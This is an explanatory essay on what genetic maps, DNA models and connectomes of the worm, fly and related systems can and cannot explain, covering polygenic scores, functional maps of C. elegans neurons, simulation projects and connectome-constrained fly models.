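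Researchers can estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all of their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar conditions, any extra resemblance between identical twins reflects the half that fraternal twins don't share. Doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins therefore gives the heritability. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.8. Actual twin studies of height also give about 80 percent, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

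Once they had the genome, researchers could look for the variants responsible. In a genome-wide association study, they check hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, to see which versions are more common in taller people. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three studies of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 relevant regions, which explained only about 5 percent of the variation. In 2010 a study of over 180,000 people raised this to 180 regions and about 10 percent. Geneticists called the rest "missing heritability".

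Much of the heritability that early studies missed was in common variants whose effects were too small for them to detect. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants. In people of European ancestry, these explain 40 percent of the variation in height, nearly all that common variants can explain. The variants fall in regions that cover about 21 percent of the genome. The other 79 percent contributes almost nothing through common variants, although some geneticists had predicted that a large enough study would implicate practically every gene.

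*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added rarer variants by using the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry. It estimated the variants' combined contribution without identifying which ones matter. Even among people who aren't close relatives, some pairs share slightly more DNA than others. If those pairs are also slightly more alike in height, the strength of the pattern shows how much all 40 million variants together contribute to differences in height.

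The whole-genome estimate of the heritability of height was 71 percent. The estimate from relatives in the same database was 88 percent, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Across 34 traits, the whole-genome estimate averaged 88 percent of the family-based one, compared with 80 percent for height. The estimate also depends on the method. A second calculation gave 86 percent for height, which fell to 70 percent after the researchers corrected for the tendency of tall people to have children with each other.

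Some of the remaining gap may not be genetic. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that siblings share more of their environment than cousins do, so estimates based on relatives can count the effects of a shared environment as inherited. Some of the gap may also come from very rare variants and large rearrangements of DNA, which the main analysis left out.

### Predicting height without explaining it

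Researchers predict someone's height from DNA by calculating a polygenic score. They multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and add up the results. Suppose three variants add 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 cm per copy, and someone carries two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third. Their predicted height is 0.4 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.45 cm more than that of a person with no copies. The real calculation works the same way but uses 12,111 variants.

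A score that explains 40 percent of the variation in height only modestly improves the prediction for one person. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, guessing the average will be right to within about 14 cm for 95 percent of men. Using the score reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 7 × √0.6, or 5.4 cm, and the 95 percent margin to about 11 cm.

People could predict a child's height about as well from the parents' heights long before DNA was discovered. Yengo and colleagues found that the average height of the two parents explains about 44 percent of the variation in height, while their best genetic score, which used over a million variants, explained 45 percent. Combining the two explained 55 percent, because the score can also distinguish between siblings, who have the same parents.

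It also works much less well in other populations. In people of mainly African ancestry, the 12,111 variants explain only about 10 percent of the variation. People inherit DNA in long pieces, so a variant associated with height may have no effect itself but sit near one that does. Populations differ in which neighbouring variants occur together, so a marker that helps predict height in one may not in another. Yengo and colleagues calculate that such differences, along with differences in how common the variants are, could account for up to 84 percent of the lost accuracy. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* noted in 2013 that researchers had only rarely shown a variant from these studies to be a cause.

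An explanation of height would have to describe how children grow. Cartilage cells near the ends of the long bones divide and swell, bone replaces them, and the process stops after puberty. A biologist would want to know which variants speed up or slow down each step, and at what age. The score contains none of this information. If a famine stunted a whole generation, the score would still predict the heights those children would have reached if well fed. Yengo and colleagues call identifying the genes and mechanisms behind the variants "a key bottleneck".

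The map does offer some clues, because its variants cluster near genes already known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. The densest cluster, with 25 variants, is near *ACAN*, a gene that causes unusually short stature when damaged. But people who favour partial maps are right on at least one question, because researchers didn't need a complete map to find the broad groups of genes involved. Yengo and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller samples and found that about 250,000 people were enough, a twentieth of the full study. The millions of extra people improved the predictions and helped locate more of the relevant DNA, but the biology they revealed was much the same.

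### Neural networks trained on DNA

Some newer models learn from the sequence itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts measurements such as how active a gene will be in a certain type of cell. A researcher can change one letter and compare the predictions. This is an advance on a polygenic score because it predicts what a change to the DNA would do inside a cell. However, the model is itself a large neural network, so even when a prediction is correct, the researcher may not know why the letter matters.

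Interpretability tools might help explain the genome. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from all the main branches of life. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* described using SAEs to look for features in it. Some features matched protein-coding stretches of DNA, or the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Others matched coils and sheets in the folded protein, although the model was trained only on DNA. Goodfire also tried to steer the model toward designing new protein structures, but found this considerably harder than steering a language model and reported only early signs of success.

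It is impressive that a model can learn the shapes of proteins from DNA sequences. But the researchers recognised these features by comparing them with what biologists had already labelled, much as Jonas and Kording did with the six signals from their chip. The researchers also concentrated on the layer whose features looked most interesting at first inspection. Goodfire hopes the method will uncover unknown biology, but a feature that matches no existing label might be a discovery or an accident of how the SAE divided up the activations. Finding out would require experiments on living cells.

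## Forty years with the wiring diagram of the worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, longer than for any other animal. Each of the 302 neurons in the diagram by White and colleagues has a name, such as AVDL or RID, and researchers can find the same neuron in almost any worm. One laboratory can therefore test another's claims about a particular cell, which is rarely possible in a mouse.

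White belonged to the research group of Sydney Brenner, who had chosen the worm because it was small enough to study completely. Brenner wanted to know how genes determine behaviour. Genes help to build the nervous system that produces behaviour, so he needed to know how that system was put together. *CeDNe* recounts that in his Nobel lecture he was still looking ahead to "CellMaps", which would combine molecular, anatomical and functional information about an organism. The paper presents software for combining the worm's many datasets, because researchers still had no framework that could handle them all.

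The 1986 map had gaps. White's team pieced it together from five worms, according to the magazine Asterisk. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues describe a major gap in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres along the belly. Earlier researchers had filled it by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. The map Varshney's team published in 2011 has 279 neurons outside the pharynx (the feeding organ) and 2,194 one-way synaptic connections between them, according to *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*. In 2019, more than three decades after the first map, Cook and colleagues published more complete maps of both sexes that also included the muscles.

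### The circuit for touch

A worm touched near the head backs away, and one touched near the tail moves forward. Martin Chalfie and colleagues, including White and Brenner, explained this in 1985 using the same electron microscope pictures. They started from six sensory neurons that detect gentle touch and followed their connections to interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons, and then to the motor neurons that drive the muscles.

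The sensors near the head connect to a pair of interneurons called AVD. AVD connects to another pair, AVA, which drives the motor neurons for crawling backward. The sensors near the tail connect to a pair called PVC, which connects through another pair, AVB, to the motor neurons for crawling forward. Chalfie's team tested these routes by killing particular cells with a laser and then touching the worms. Worms needed PVC to respond to touch near the tail. Young worms needed AVD to respond to touch near the head, but a second route developed as they matured.

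This is an explanation in the full sense because it is far shorter than the wiring diagram and predicts what a worm will fail to do when it loses a particular cell. Later experiments with other methods agree with it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, cite evidence that AVD is active when a worm backs away from a stimulus but not when it reverses spontaneously. They also made AVA sensitive to light, and these worms reversed more often under blue light than ordinary worms.

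The map made the work manageable by narrowing down which neurons might be involved. Without it, researchers might have had to kill each of the 302 neurons in turn. Even that could have missed a response with a backup route, and checking for those by killing two neurons at a time would have meant testing up to 45,451 pairs. But Chalfie's team also needed a simple behaviour to explain, and they needed to kill neurons with a laser to get evidence that the pictures could not provide.

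Researchers still use the map in this way. They knew that a neuron called AVJ had a role in egg-laying and moving forward, but the wiring diagram shows that it also connects to AVD. When Randi and colleagues stimulated the right AVJ, the right AVD responded, so AVJ probably helps coordinate backward movement too. Other researchers have used the map to choose targets among its hubs, the neurons with unusually many connections. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes experiments in which inhibiting several hubs at once disrupted the coordination of activity across the whole brain.

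Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, divides the newer wiring diagrams into ten groups of closely connected neurons and matches them to broad kinds of behaviour. He uses the connections to suggest what unstudied neurons do. He acknowledges that the circuits behind behaviour "remain incompletely described" and that the functions of many neurons are unknown. Researchers published the touch circuit a year before the full map and have not been able to repeat that success for the rest of the worm.

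### What the pictures leave out

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet, but it doesn't directly show whether the first excites or inhibits the second, or how strongly.

Suppose a touch sensor connects to a motor neuron directly, and also indirectly through an interneuron. Measure each neuron's activity as the change from its resting level. If the motor neuron rises above that level the worm backs away, and if it falls below it the worm moves forward. A touch raises the sensor by 1. The direct connection has a strength of 0.5, and the connection from the sensor to the interneuron has a strength of 1. Only the last connection, from the interneuron to the motor neuron, varies:

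| Last connection | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Change in motor neuron | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, +1 | 0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | Backs away |
| Inhibitory, −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Moves forward |
| Inhibitory, −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No response |

All three worms have the same wiring diagram. Reversing the sign of one connection reverses the behaviour, and halving the strength of the inhibitory connection abolishes it. The third worm has a direct synapse from the sensor to the motor neuron, but stimulating the sensor does not affect the motor neuron.

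Modellers often guess the sign of a connection from the chemical that the first neuron releases. *Neural Interactome*, which describes an interactive simulation of the worm, treats neurons that release GABA as inhibitory and those that release glutamate or acetylcholine as excitatory. This is a sensible start, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. The neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, so this rule would class it as excitatory. When Randi and colleagues stimulated it, however, the activity of the sensory neuron OLLR fell. OLL neurons have a channel that opens in response to acetylcholine and lets in chloride, which inhibits the cell.

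The strength of a connection is just as hard to read from the pictures. Modellers commonly assume that a connection with more synapses is stronger. *Connectomes* warns that the relationship is probably not linear, and calls a simulation built this way "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

Each neuron also has its own dynamics. It may respond quickly or slowly, and its response may depend on its activity a moment before. *Neural Interactome* notes that, in recordings, the voltage of *C. elegans* neurons varies gradually, without the sharp spikes typical of human neurons. Researchers can measure such properties by attaching electrodes to a cell, but only for about three neurons at a time, according to Asterisk.

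In 2013, Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm, and Eve Marder, who studies the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, reviewed what connectomes could and could not explain. They wrote that nobody could go from a wiring diagram alone "to the dynamics of even two neurons" (quoted in Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023, *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*).

Recordings without a wiring diagram can be ambiguous too. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder recalls that when she and Judith Eisen studied three types of lobster neuron, they realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits would fit their recordings. They found the right one only by using light to kill neurons, singly and in pairs.

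Neurons can also signal without using the wiring, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a suitable receptor. In 2023, researchers published a map of these possible connections in the worm, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have the receptors for it. The average neuron has more peptide connections than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. However, some connections on the map may carry little signal, because a neuron can have the right receptor but be too far away to receive much of the peptide.

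Finally, no two worms have exactly the same wiring. *Neural Interactome* reports that over 75 percent of connections recur from one animal to the next, so many may still differ. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms at different ages, which made it possible to tell common connections from rare ones. For example, the right AVD neuron connects directly to the left one in only one of the four maps that Randi and colleagues consulted, and only by a very weak gap junction.

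### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, where Randi and colleagues worked, set out to measure what the pictures don't show. The researchers bred worms whose neurons carried three additions: a light-sensitive system that activates the cell, a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises (a good sign that a neuron is active), and coloured markers that helped them identify each neuron.

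They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light, lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, at one neuron in the head and watched the others. A single pulse could therefore test more than a hundred pairs of neurons. By combining results from 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs, or 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head. They observed some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

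The researchers counted a pair of neurons as functionally connected if the second responded reliably when they stimulated the first. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed this test. They required separate statistical evidence to declare that a pair had no functional connection, and for many of the remaining pairs they could not tell either way. About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

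The results partly agreed with the wiring diagram. Neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs that the researchers could classify had no functional connection. To make a fairer comparison, the team built a model in which signals could travel along every route in the wiring diagram. They set each connection's strength from synapse counts and its sign from gene activity.

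This model predicted the strength of neurons' responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time would have (its R² was below 0). When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their own measurements, without allowing any new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

They suspected that neuropeptides were part of the problem, so they repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses fitted the wiring diagram somewhat better. The clearest case was RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. Stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. In the mutants, the responses were weaker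 or absent.

The researchers also looked for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. That is small compared with 1,310, but it excludes pairs that use both synapses and peptides. Some of the peptide signals acted in less than a second, whereas biologists had mostly thought that neuropeptides acted more slowly, making neurons more or less excitable. This speed makes it seriously difficult to add them to the model later as a minor correction.

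The functional map also has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawl at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their neurons may not signal normally. Responses varied between trials and between animals, and some changed sign. Stimulating neurons one at a time cannot show what happens when two are active together. The wiring model's poor score could also partly reflect its assumptions about timing and other properties. But whether or not the model was good, the directly wired pairs that failed to respond and the neurons that responded to RID are evidence against relying on the wiring alone.

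### How a poor match can still predict

Leifer's laboratory then asked whether the two maps at least had a similar overall organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to group the same 188 head neurons in each map into communities by their patterns of connection. It found 20 communities in the wiring and six in the functional map.

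The communities in the two maps had little in common, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The score was even lower when the algorithm had to find the same number of communities in both maps. The hubs were mostly different neurons too. Only one pair, AVEL and AVER, which help to drive backward movement, belonged to the core group of hubs in both maps.

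The main exception was the pharynx, which formed its own community in both the wiring diagram and the functional map. This is unsurprising, because it has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Dvali and colleagues conclude that perhaps only the most pronounced features of a wiring diagram will reappear in a functional map. Their functional hubs might partly reflect which neurons they observed most often, but they found that this did not explain all of the difference.

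A second preprint from the same laboratory is much more encouraging. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Leifer and Jonathan Pillow trained a model on recordings from the stimulation experiments. The model could use connections only where the wiring diagram has a synapse, but it learned their strengths from the recordings. They then compared its predictions with responses in worms it had not trained on.

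The model matched the responses of individual neurons 92 percent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. If the repeated measurements had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses. A model can hardly be expected to predict a worm better than other worms do, but the score does not mean that the model predicted 92 percent of what the neurons did.

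The comparison with other wiring is better evidence that the connectome matters. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept their number the same, the model performed much worse. Adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve it.

Both preprints can be right, because two maps can look very different even when one produces the other. If ten neurons are in a row and each excites the next, the wiring diagram has nine connections. If the signal does not fade, stimulating the first neuron activates the other nine, stimulating the second activates eight, and so on, giving 45 functional connections. Only nine of these match a wire, although the wires cause all 45. Conversely, in the example of the worm that did not respond to touch, a direct wire produced no functional connection because two routes cancelled out. Dvali's team compared the shapes of the two networks,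 while Creamer's team let signals travel through the wires and compared the results.

Their model also had information that the wiring diagram lacks, because it learned the strengths and signs of the connections from living worms. This can't be the whole reason for its success, because Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting strengths and signs and still got poor agreement. But their fit made simplifying assumptions, while Creamer's team trained a model of how activity changes over time. The two teams also scored their models differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.

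The role of the neuropeptides is less clear. Randi's mutants show that some responses depend on them, even if adding connections does not improve the model. The model's synapses may be reproducing signals that really travel by another route. Almost any two neurons in the worm are only a few steps apart, so a model whose connection strengths can be adjusted freely has many ways to get a signal from one to the other. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in either study, told The Transmitter that researchers cannot tell where the causality in the model comes from. Creamer thinks that signals outside the synapses may be a small part of the total but very important for particular connections.

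One way to find out would be to remove the peptides and test whether the model predicts the resulting change without further training. Predicting normal worms well would not be enough to answer the question.

The dispute is older than these preprints. In 2021, the researchers who introduced the coloured markers, led by Eviatar Yemini, compared recordings of named neurons with the connectome and found no correlation. Yemini recalls that some colleagues could not believe the result, while others saw it as a natural difference between hardware and software. Another team replicated the result the following year. Yemini's study relied on spontaneous activity, which can show that two neurons are active together but not that either influences the other. Leifer's team avoided this problem by stimulating the neurons directly.

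### Attempts to build a worm in software

Programmers tried to simulate the worm long before they had these measurements. Asterisk's history starts with a model of crawling in 1991 and two more ambitious plans in the late 1990s that were never realized. In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head. They did not know the electrical properties of the real worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond correctly.

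That approach can reproduce the worm's behaviour with the wrong mechanism. In the three-neuron example, the first worm's motor neuron rises by 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the direct connection and 1 from the indirect one. A model with a direct connection of 1.5 and an interneuron that had no effect would behave identically. If someone killed the interneuron, the real motor neuron would rise by only 0.5, but the model would still predict 1.5. Haspel and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to work out from behaviour alone how neurons interact.

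The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began on the first day of 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted his New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a graduate student in neuroscience, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team. Its contributors, a decentralised group of academics, have built an open-source model using what was known about the worm's muscles, its wiring and the physics of swimming. They also started an inventory of the ion channels in the worm's neurons. Asterisk reports that the project still exists but has made little progress in the past ten years toward a scientific simulation of the whole brain.

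David Dalrymple tried to get the missing data. In his MIT project, Nemaload, he planned to use light to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, and in 2025 Asterisk still described worm simulation as an open problem. His plan resembled what Leifer's laboratory later did, so he seems to have identified the right kind of data but badly underestimated how long it would take to get them.

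BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects a detailed model of part of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The virtual worm wriggles toward food, and its body affects what it senses next, as in a real animal. This improves on simulating a brain without a body. But the researchers still had to estimate many of the neurons' properties by fitting them to data, and many different sets of values could produce a worm that finds food.

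Other modellers have chosen a smaller target. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and backward. The modellers stimulated these simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's measurements. A model of a few neurons can't show whether a whole worm can be simulated, but this kind of comparison is a much harder test than whether a virtual animal moves convincingly.

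### Bad luck, missing data or a mistake in principle

Haspel and colleagues argue that OpenWorm failed because "the available data was the limiting factor all along", and they propose to collect the missing data. They define reverse engineering as working out how each neuron's output depends on all of its inputs, then combining the results into a model that can be connected to a simulated body. Such a model should predict what the worm will do under any manipulation, including ones nobody has tried.

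They plan to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. On average, about two neurons in each worm would respond, in a different random combination each time. One automated set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year. There are about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, so measuring the effect of every neuron on every other looks feasible. They estimate from simulations and calculations that they would need the equivalent of about 250 days of continuous recording from the whole nervous system, but stress that this is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the worm's neurons are.

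Combinations could make the task much harder. There are about 4.5 million groups of three neurons, so 50,000 worms with three light-sensitive neurons each would cover only about 1 percent of them. Haspel and colleagues expect machine learning to predict the effects of the combinations they don't test. This will work if the effects of two neurons together are usually close to what one would expect from each separately, or follow some other regular pattern, but not if many combinations have irregular effects.

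Another obstacle is that worms differ from one another and change over time. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the activity of some neurons reflects different aspects of behaviour depending on the worm's state. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* adds that a worm can learn within a minute, so a functional map averaged over many trials will miss some of what matters. Averaging across animals can also mislead, because a connection that is excitatory in half of them and equally inhibitory in the other half has an average strength of zero, which is wrong for every animal.

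Haspel's team wants to measure these differences instead of averaging them away, and to build many simulated worms that vary as much as real ones do. This is a reasonable way to handle variation between animals, but the team has no comparable plan for learning, which they exclude from their list of behaviours because it takes too long for their experiments.

Supporters of simulation can also fairly say that nobody has yet given the worm a large, coordinated programme of stimulation and recording. OpenWorm relied on scattered academics and Nemaload lasted about a year, while the European Union and its partners spent hundreds of millions of euros on the Human Brain Project. But the people who make this argument have an interest in it, since Haspel's paper proposes such a programme and the Asterisk article comes from someone working on a simulation. The Human Brain Project also fell short despite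 its funding.

Some of the disagreement comes from stating the claim imprecisely. Nobody can simulate a worm from its wiring diagram alone, even in principle, because the same diagram is compatible with opposite behaviours. Haspel and colleagues accept this. We don't yet know whether someone could do it with the wiring diagram and enough measurements of living worms, but the results from Creamer's team are a good reason to try.

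Researchers can always blame a model's failure on missing data, because there is always more to collect. The Transmitter's essay in favour of simulating brains from the bottom up lists what researchers now have for the worm: the connectome, the gene activity of every cell, and recordings and stimulation of single neurons throughout the nervous system. If a model built from all of this failed, its makers could still point to the glia (the cells that support neurons), to the changing shape of the body, or to measurements that were too slow. Haspel and colleagues reduce this problem by listing in advance what their model should do, including crawling, turning, feeding, laying eggs and mating. They don't say how closely the simulated worms would have to match real ones, so their proposal lacks a numerical standard like the one the genome project used to decide when to stop.

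## Do larger connectomes predict more? The fly and the mouse

The worm's wiring diagram leaves out the signs, strengths and timing of its connections. An adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm and far more connections to measure, yet two models built from its wiring have correctly predicted what many of its neurons do.

### The maps of the fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports 139,255 neurons in the brain of one female fly, joined by 54.5 million synapses. Software traced each neuron through electron microscope images, and FlyWire, an online community of scientists and volunteers, spent about 33 person-years correcting the traces. Proofreaders rechecked 826 of the neurons and changed very little.

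The map's synapses are much less complete than its neurons. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but the diagram can include a synapse only if the neurons on both sides are known. The team could assign 94 percent of the sending ends to a neuron but only 45 percent of the receiving ends, which are mostly on tiny twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The diagram therefore includes about 42 percent of the detected synapses. It includes no electrical synapses because the images weren't sharp enough to show them.

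These losses do limited damage because two connected neurons usually share several synapses. If each synapse had a 58 percent chance of being lost, independently of the others, a connection with ten synapses would lose all of them less than 1 percent of the time. The real risk is higher because losing one twig can remove several synapses at once.

The fly map is also a fairly good guide to other flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares it with the "hemibrain", an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections with more than ten synapses usually appeared in both, although the number of synapses in each connection varied surprisingly widely. The FlyWire brain had almost twice as many of the most common type of neuron in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning.

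FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it omits the nerve cord, which helps control the legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male, with 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports 125 million synaptic connections, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the work took 44 years of human labour.

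Another team mapped the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior new embodied connectome reveals*, the team found that local loops seem to control much of the body, with weaker long-range connections linking them. These conclusions rest on estimates of how strongly one neuron influences another, and experimenters still need to check those estimates in living flies.

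### A simulated eye that learned to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. They took the wiring of 64 types of neuron from earlier partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns, which correspond to facets of the eye. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

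They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike and that, between the same two types, ten synapses are twice as strong as five. They used data on the cells' transmitters and receptors to determine which connections excite and which inhibit. This left 734 unknown numbers, which were the resting voltage and response speed of each neuron type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

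To set these numbers, the team showed video clips to the simulated eye and trained the model to work out how each part of the picture was moving. The training used no recordings of neurons. A second, smaller network turned the neurons' activity into an answer, but it received the activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself. The team trained 50 versions of the model, then compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

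Some visual neurons respond more strongly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The best model got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 neurons detect the motion of dark edges, and that the neurons feeding into them do not detect motion. However, the models' Tm4 neurons responded to a brief flash of light in the opposite way from real Tm4 neurons.

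The perfect score on brightness is limited evidence that the training helped. Lappalainen and colleagues also tried models with the real wiring and signs but random values for the unknown numbers, and these predicted the brightness preferences accurately too. An inhibitory connection turns a response to brightening into a response to darkening, and a second one turns it back. The wiring and signs are therefore often enough to work out a neuron's preference, even without the connection strengths.

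The untrained random models were poor at predicting which neurons detect motion and in which direction. Trained models also predicted poorly when they included only which types of neuron connect to which others, without the detailed wiring.

### What the task added to the wiring

Suppose a neuron receives excitation from one point in the fly's view and equally strong inhibition from another point just above the first. A bright edge takes one unit of time to move between the points, and each sends the neuron a brief pulse when the edge passes.

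If the inhibition arrives one unit late, the neuron can distinguish upward from downward motion. An edge moving up triggers excitation at time 0 and inhibition at time 2, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down passes the upper point at time 0, so its delayed inhibition arrives at time 1, together with the excitation from the lower point. The two cancel, and the neuron does not respond. Without the delay, the excitation and inhibition would arrive at different times in both cases, so the neuron would respond to both directions.

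The wiring diagram is the same with or without the delay, but only the version with the delay helps a network detect motion, so training on motion favours that version. The best trained models detected motion in roughly this way, combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition, and earlier recordings from real T4 neurons support the same mechanism.

The motion task did not determine how every neuron in the models responded. Real T4c neurons, a subtype of T4, respond to upward motion. T4c also responded to upward motion in some of the 50 models, but in others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the correct models and 5.316 for the reversed ones, a difference of less than half a percent. In the reversed models, two neurons that inhibit T4c from opposite sides, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their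 preferences for brightening and darkening. An experimenter who recorded only T4c could rule out the reversed models, and would then also know the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

The method also depends on researchers knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies extensively, but the visual system does other things too, and for many parts of the brain nobody could write down a suitable task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) instead inferred function from the wiring. He predicted that six types of neuron help the fly see shapes, and left this for others to test.

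### How many neurons someone has to record

Recording T4c also settled the preferences of two other neurons. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) study how well recordings of a few neurons can predict the activity of the others. One artificial network, the teacher, stands in for a brain. A second network, the student, has the same wiring but is not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They train the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then check whether it also predicts the activity of the rest.

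A student network given the wiring diagram predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance after matching only a small number of recorded ones. The minimum number depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many separate signals are needed to describe what all the neurons are doing), not on the size of the network. Student networks without the wiring diagram failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

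This is encouraging for mapping large brains, because a hundred times as many neurons need not require a hundred times as many recordings. But even the two teachers based on real fly circuits were artificial networks, and the only unknowns were the properties of single neurons. A real brain also has neuropeptides and other signals that travel outside the wiring, and more recordings may not compensate for leaving them out of a model.

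Lappalainen and colleagues found another reason why size alone may not be the main obstacle. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the networks' activity using only a record of which neurons were connected. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. A network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do the same task, so training is more likely to find the right one. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was.

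By this standard, the fly is easier than the worm. A typical neuron inside the fly's brain receives input from 11 others, counting only connections with at least five synapses, and a typical worm neuron receives input from about 10. But the fly's brain has far more neurons, so it is much more sparsely connected.

### One free number for the whole brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used the FlyWire diagram to simulate about 127,000 neurons without any training. Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses, and the voltage gradually returns to rest. At −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The model treats each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on a statistical prediction of its transmitter.

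Shiu and colleagues took almost all of the model's physical values from earlier work. The only free parameter was how much a single synapse changes a neuron's voltage. They treated every neuron as identical and assumed that none fires unless something stimulates it, which is not true of a real fly.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations.

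The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 percent. But predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87 percent, because most types of neuron do not make a fly extend its proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that had an effect.

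Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Leaving out the 106-type experiment reduces this to 84 percent.

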